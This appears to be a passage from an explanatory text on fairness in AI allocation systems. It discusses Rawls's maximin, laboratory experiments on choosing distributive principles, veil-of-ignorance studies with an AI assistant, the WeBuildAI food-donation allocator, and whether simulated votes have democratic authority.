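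In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls added that the principle was for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. This answers the antibiotic case, but it means a designer can't simply cite Rawls to support an allocator that gives every kidney to the worst-off patient.

### What groups chose in the laboratory

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer thought philosophers were unlikely to work out alone what a varied group would agree on, so they asked groups to decide. Their book *Choosing Justice* (1992) reports on 98 experiments with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. The students read about four principles for distributing income and had to pass a test on them. In the basic version, they also made practice choices that earned them small sums. The group then discussed the principles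 for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. In most of the experiments, the decision had to be unanimous. The chosen principle picked out a set of incomes from a list the students hadn't seen, and each student drew one of those incomes at random. If a group didn't agree, the researchers picked the set at random.

One of the practice problems shows how the principles differ. It offered four income distributions, each with five classes. The averages below assume the classes are equally large.

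| Principle | Average income | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | $21,600 | $12,000 |
| Highest average with a minimum of $13,000 | $21,200 | $14,000 |
| Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 | $20,000 | $13,000 |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | $18,200 | $15,000 |

All seven groups that failed to reach a required unanimous decision were in Poland, where the experimenters asked for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. Of the 81 groups that made a choice, only one chose maximin, ten chose the highest average, and about three in four chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, had already found an overwhelming preference for this last principle in the first of these experiments.

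In their discussions, students worried about people going hungry but also wanted to reward work and keep the chance of a high income. One liked the guaranteed minimum because "you're not going to walk away empty". The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, had argued similarly against Rawls that people insure their houses because a fire would ruin them, but this doesn't mean they want to make the worst outcome as good as possible no matter what they give up.

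The practice problem makes the compromise look attractive. A guaranteed minimum raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers average income by only $400, while moving from there to maximin raises the lowest income by another $1,000 but lowers the average by a further $3,000. The researchers chose these figures, and less favourable ones might have produced more disagreement. The students also kept their personalities and political opinions, which Rawls's parties lack, and had only small sums at stake.

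The groups agreed less about how high the minimum should be. The average minimum was between $10,269 and $11,272 a year at the three North American sites, slightly above a hypothetical poverty line of $10,000, but $19,733 in Poland. In the coin example, the most popular principle selects Plan A if the guaranteed minimum is 5 coins or less, Plan C if it is 6 or 7, and no plan if it is higher. Two groups could therefore agree on the principle and still want different plans, much as supporters of sufficiency can disagree about what is enough.

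### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger and colleagues applied the veil to AI in five studies with 2,508 online participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in fields ranging from sparse to dense. An AI assistant would add to some people's harvests, and the participant chose the principle it followed. It could collect as many trees as possible by helping people in the dense fields, or it could help those who were most disadvantaged at the start. Participants in the control condition knew their own field before choosing, while the others found out afterwards. In most of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other three members were people, although they were computer players.

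The veil made people more likely to help the worst off in four of the five studies. The effect was largest in the first study, which was small, with an odds ratio of 9.3. The odds ratios in the two largest studies were 2.6 and 2.2. With an odds ratio of 2.6, if 50 percent of people who knew their position chose to help the worst off, about 72 percent would do so behind the veil.

This result looks more favourable to Rawls than the earlier experiments, but people had only two principles to choose from. Someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum and then as many trees as possible had to choose between the two. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles. The two sets of results are compatible if the veil makes people care more about the worst off but still care about other things.

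The researchers also asked whether people chose out of fairness or caution. They coded participants' written explanations for mentions of fairness and measured attitudes to risk with a questionnaire. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 percent. The comparison isn't quite even, because people wrote the explanations after choosing, to explain that choice, while the questionnaire asked about risk in general. The two motives are also hard to separate. *Biases in choices about fairness* describes studies in which people who were more averse to risk were also more averse to inequality.

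Participants in the fourth study knew that the other players were computers, and the veil still made them more likely to help the worst off. This might suggest that they were acting out of caution, but mentions of fairness accounted for 30 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 9 percent. Weidinger and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off when their choice affected other people than when it affected only themselves. Caution and fairness probably both play a part.

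In the fifth study, the principles appeared only as charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no reliable effect. The researchers suggest that people need a description in words to start thinking about the morality of a choice. Another possible explanation is that the phrase "most disadvantaged" nudges people towards one answer. Either way, designers who want to consult the public must choose how to word the options, and the wording may affect the result.

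After the harvest, participants learned of a new position and chose again. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off, and would now lose by it, stuck with their choice. Only 30 percent did so in the control condition. Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's idea that people would still endorse such principles once the veil lifts. But the people in the control condition had been in poor fields when they picked the principle that helped those fields, so many were presumably following their own interest both times. The second choice was also hypothetical, so it cost nobody any money.

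In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers called their study "only a part of the puzzle". They wanted to see whether the results would hold for other uses of AI and in more cultures, and said it was still an open question how to choose values through a fair and inclusive process.

### Models that vote on deliveries

A veil is hard to maintain in a working organization, where everybody knows their job. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), instead asked people with known and conflicting interests to design an allocator together. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity whose food data appeared earlier. Shops and caterers offer the charity surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organization for each donation, and a volunteer delivers it. Dispatchers had often chosen whichever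 organization was convenient, and 20 percent of the organizations received 70 percent of the donations.

To model participants' priorities, the researchers asked each person 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation. The organizations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and when they last received food. A computer used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who stayed to the end and compared the two models, ten said the one trained on their answers represented them better, and five chose the rule they had written.

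For each new donation, all 23 models rank the available organizations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Participants had discussed how much influence each group should have, and the researchers used the average of their answers.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
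| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Lee and colleagues then replayed 1,760 past donations. The Gini coefficient of the number of donations per organization was 0.42 under the combined models, compared with 0.68 under the human dispatchers and 0.32 when a computer chose at random. The models also sent more food to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The simulation doesn't show whether every organization would have accepted its food or whether a volunteer would have come forward. Still, the dispatchers had divided the donations so unevenly that, in the simulation, the models could spread them much more evenly without longer trips.

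The project also shows that the choice between voting on cases and voting on principles can change a person's answer. One employee gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but travel time mattered more when she judged pairs of organizations. She chose the model based on the pairs because it suited the practical demands of her work. A man from a recipient organization chose his rule instead. He distrusted his case-by-case answers and thought policy should come from principles, even though the model trained on those answers predicted his choices better (90 percent correct, against 76 percent for his rule).

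Participants said that being consulted made the allocator fairer and increased their trust in it. But someone has to decide who gets a vote before any vote is held, and here the people with the most at stake, those who would eat the food, took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for the recipients and that the recipients knew little about how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organizations represented their interests. The participants were volunteers, and all but one were white.

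*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on "participatory AI" and found that most asked people about particular settings of a system without letting them make the important design decisions. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses school assignment to argue that collecting individual preferences may even hinder distributive justice. Parents can rank schools on a form, for example, but they can't use it to say that there are too few good schools.

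### When does a fair procedure make the result fair?

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished three relations between a procedure and a just result. In perfect procedural justice, we know independently what a just result is and have a procedure that guarantees it. If a cake should be divided equally, the person who cuts it can take the last piece. In imperfect procedural justice, we know what the result should be but can't guarantee it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes fails. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and the result is fair *because* people followed a fair procedure. If gamblers place fair bets and nobody cheats, any final distribution of their money is fair.

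Which relation applies to an allocator depends on what we already know about justice. If we were certain that maximin was the right principle, a vote would be at best an imperfect way of finding it, and a program that calculated the lowest payoff would do better. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, a lottery between them is an example of pure procedural justice. The choice of an aim fits neither case neatly. People disagree about the standard, which makes a fair procedure attractive, but hardly anyone thinks that every result of a majority vote is just. Rawls treated majority rule as an imperfect procedure because a majority can pass unjust laws.

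He also insisted that pure procedural justice requires people to carry out the procedure, so a distribution isn't fair merely because fair bets *could* have produced it. If a computer correctly predicts that Ben would win a coin toss against Ann, he still hasn't won it. This is awkward for any allocator that simulates a vote. It seems awkward for Rawls too, since he described the choice behind the veil as pure procedural justice and nobody has ever made that choice. Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement people would have made doesn't bind them as a real one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Rawls's behalf that the veil is supposed to help people work out what their beliefs about justice already commit them to, not to create new obligations. On this reading, an imagined choice can give us reasons to accept a principle without authorizing anybody to impose it.

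### Why should the losers accept a vote?

Authority is the right to make a decision that people have a duty to accept even if they think it mistaken. Richard Wollheim described a puzzle about accepting such decisions in *A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy* (1962). He pictured democracy as a machine that takes in citizens' choices and combines them by a fixed rule. Suppose a citizen chooses maximin, but the machine returns the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. She still believes that the allocator should use maximin, but as a democrat she also believes that it should use the principle that won. These two beliefs seem incompatible.

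Wollheim thought the two beliefs were compatible because one rests directly on a policy's merits and the other only indirectly, on its winning the vote. Another common answer is that the first belief is about which principle is best, while the second is about which principle officials may put into effect while people disagree. She can therefore keep campaigning for maximin without trying to sabotage the allocator. But this answer works only if she has some reason to defer to the vote, and philosophers disagree about what that reason is.

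Some people value democratic decisions for their results. Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), argues that people are entitled to democracy only if it produces better results than the alternatives. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, gave one reason to expect good results. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of picking the better of two options, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if voters usually pick the worse option, as many did in the tax experiments, the majority is almost certain to be wrong, by the same mathematics. Someone who values democracy for its results should then prefer a different procedure or better-informed voters.

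Others value a vote as a way of treating people as equals. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people disagree about justice, are biased towards their own interests and can't fully understand one another's lives. On his view, giving everyone an equal say publicly shows that nobody's judgement or interests count for less, and an outvoted citizen who overrides the decision puts her own judgement above everyone else's, even if she is right. This argument doesn't support a majority that votes to take away a minority's basic rights, because that majority is no longer treating everyone as equals.

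David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that democratic procedures must tend to produce good decisions, but that superior knowledge is not enough to justify power. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same question applies to an AI system that understands welfare economics better than any voter.

### Does a predicted vote have authority?

An allocator trained on virtual players can win thousands of simulated elections without anyone voting. This needn't matter to someone who cares only about results. Predicted votes could be better than real ones, because they can include people who are too ill or busy to take part. They can also be used where voting is impractical. A charity with more than 100 donations on a busy day could never ask 23 people to rank the recipients of each one. But someone who cares only about results has no special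 reason to predict votes, because a designer who wants people's lives to go well could try to predict that directly.

Predictions may also lack the independence that makes large votes reliable. Suppose that 520 out of 1,000 people favour maximin and 480 favour the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. If a model predicts 10 percent of each side wrongly, it will predict about 516 votes to 484, and maximin still wins. If another model is wrong only about 10 percent of maximin's supporters, it will predict 468 votes to 532, and maximin loses, even though this model is right about 95 percent of the people and the first only 90 percent. When a single model predicts everyone's vote, a mistake about one kind of person skews the predictions for all such people in the same direction. In the food project, the trained models matched between 56 and 94 percent of their owners' answers to new questions.

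Those who value votes as equal treatment have a deeper objection, which would remain even if the predictions were perfect. The calculation counts everyone once, but nobody has taken part. People can't abstain in protest, persuade a neighbour or change their minds after hearing the other side. Wollheim's citizen has a reason to defer because she and her fellow citizens each put a choice into the machine. If the machine had predicted their choices instead, she could reasonably say that nobody had decided anything yet.

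A model's legitimacy depends largely on whether the person it represents has authorized it. Shareholders often appoint a proxy to vote for them, and the vote counts because they chose the proxy and can dismiss it. The WeBuildAI models are closer to this than virtual players are. Participants knew what the models were for, and most inspected theirs, corrected it and chose the version that would represent them. The case for authorization is weaker for the eight people who left before they could compare two versions, but whose models still voted. It fails for the people who ate the food, because they had appointed nobody. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes practitioners who use human or algorithmic stand-ins when they can't involve the people affected, and warns that this could have significant drawbacks.

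The Democratic AI experiments used predicted votes in training to produce a candidate system, then let people vote on it in the tests. That seems a sensible use of each kind of vote, although the players had authority only over their own short game and couldn't decide for the rest of the public.

Koster and colleagues similarly leave implementation to elected representatives. An AI system can then propose a mechanism, as an adviser might, and citizens who dislike the mechanism know which representatives to vote out.

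How much this protects people depends on what the representatives can actually decide. An official who receives a single recommendation and has no time to study it can do little except approve it. In the food project, the dispatcher sees the 12 highest-ranked organizations, how each group ranked them and which factors counted in their favour, and then makes the final choice. Nearly all the participants wanted this human check. It gives the staff power beyond their 46 percent of the vote, but a dispatcher can know things that no model contains, such as, in one employee's example, that an organization loves peaches and bakes them into pies.
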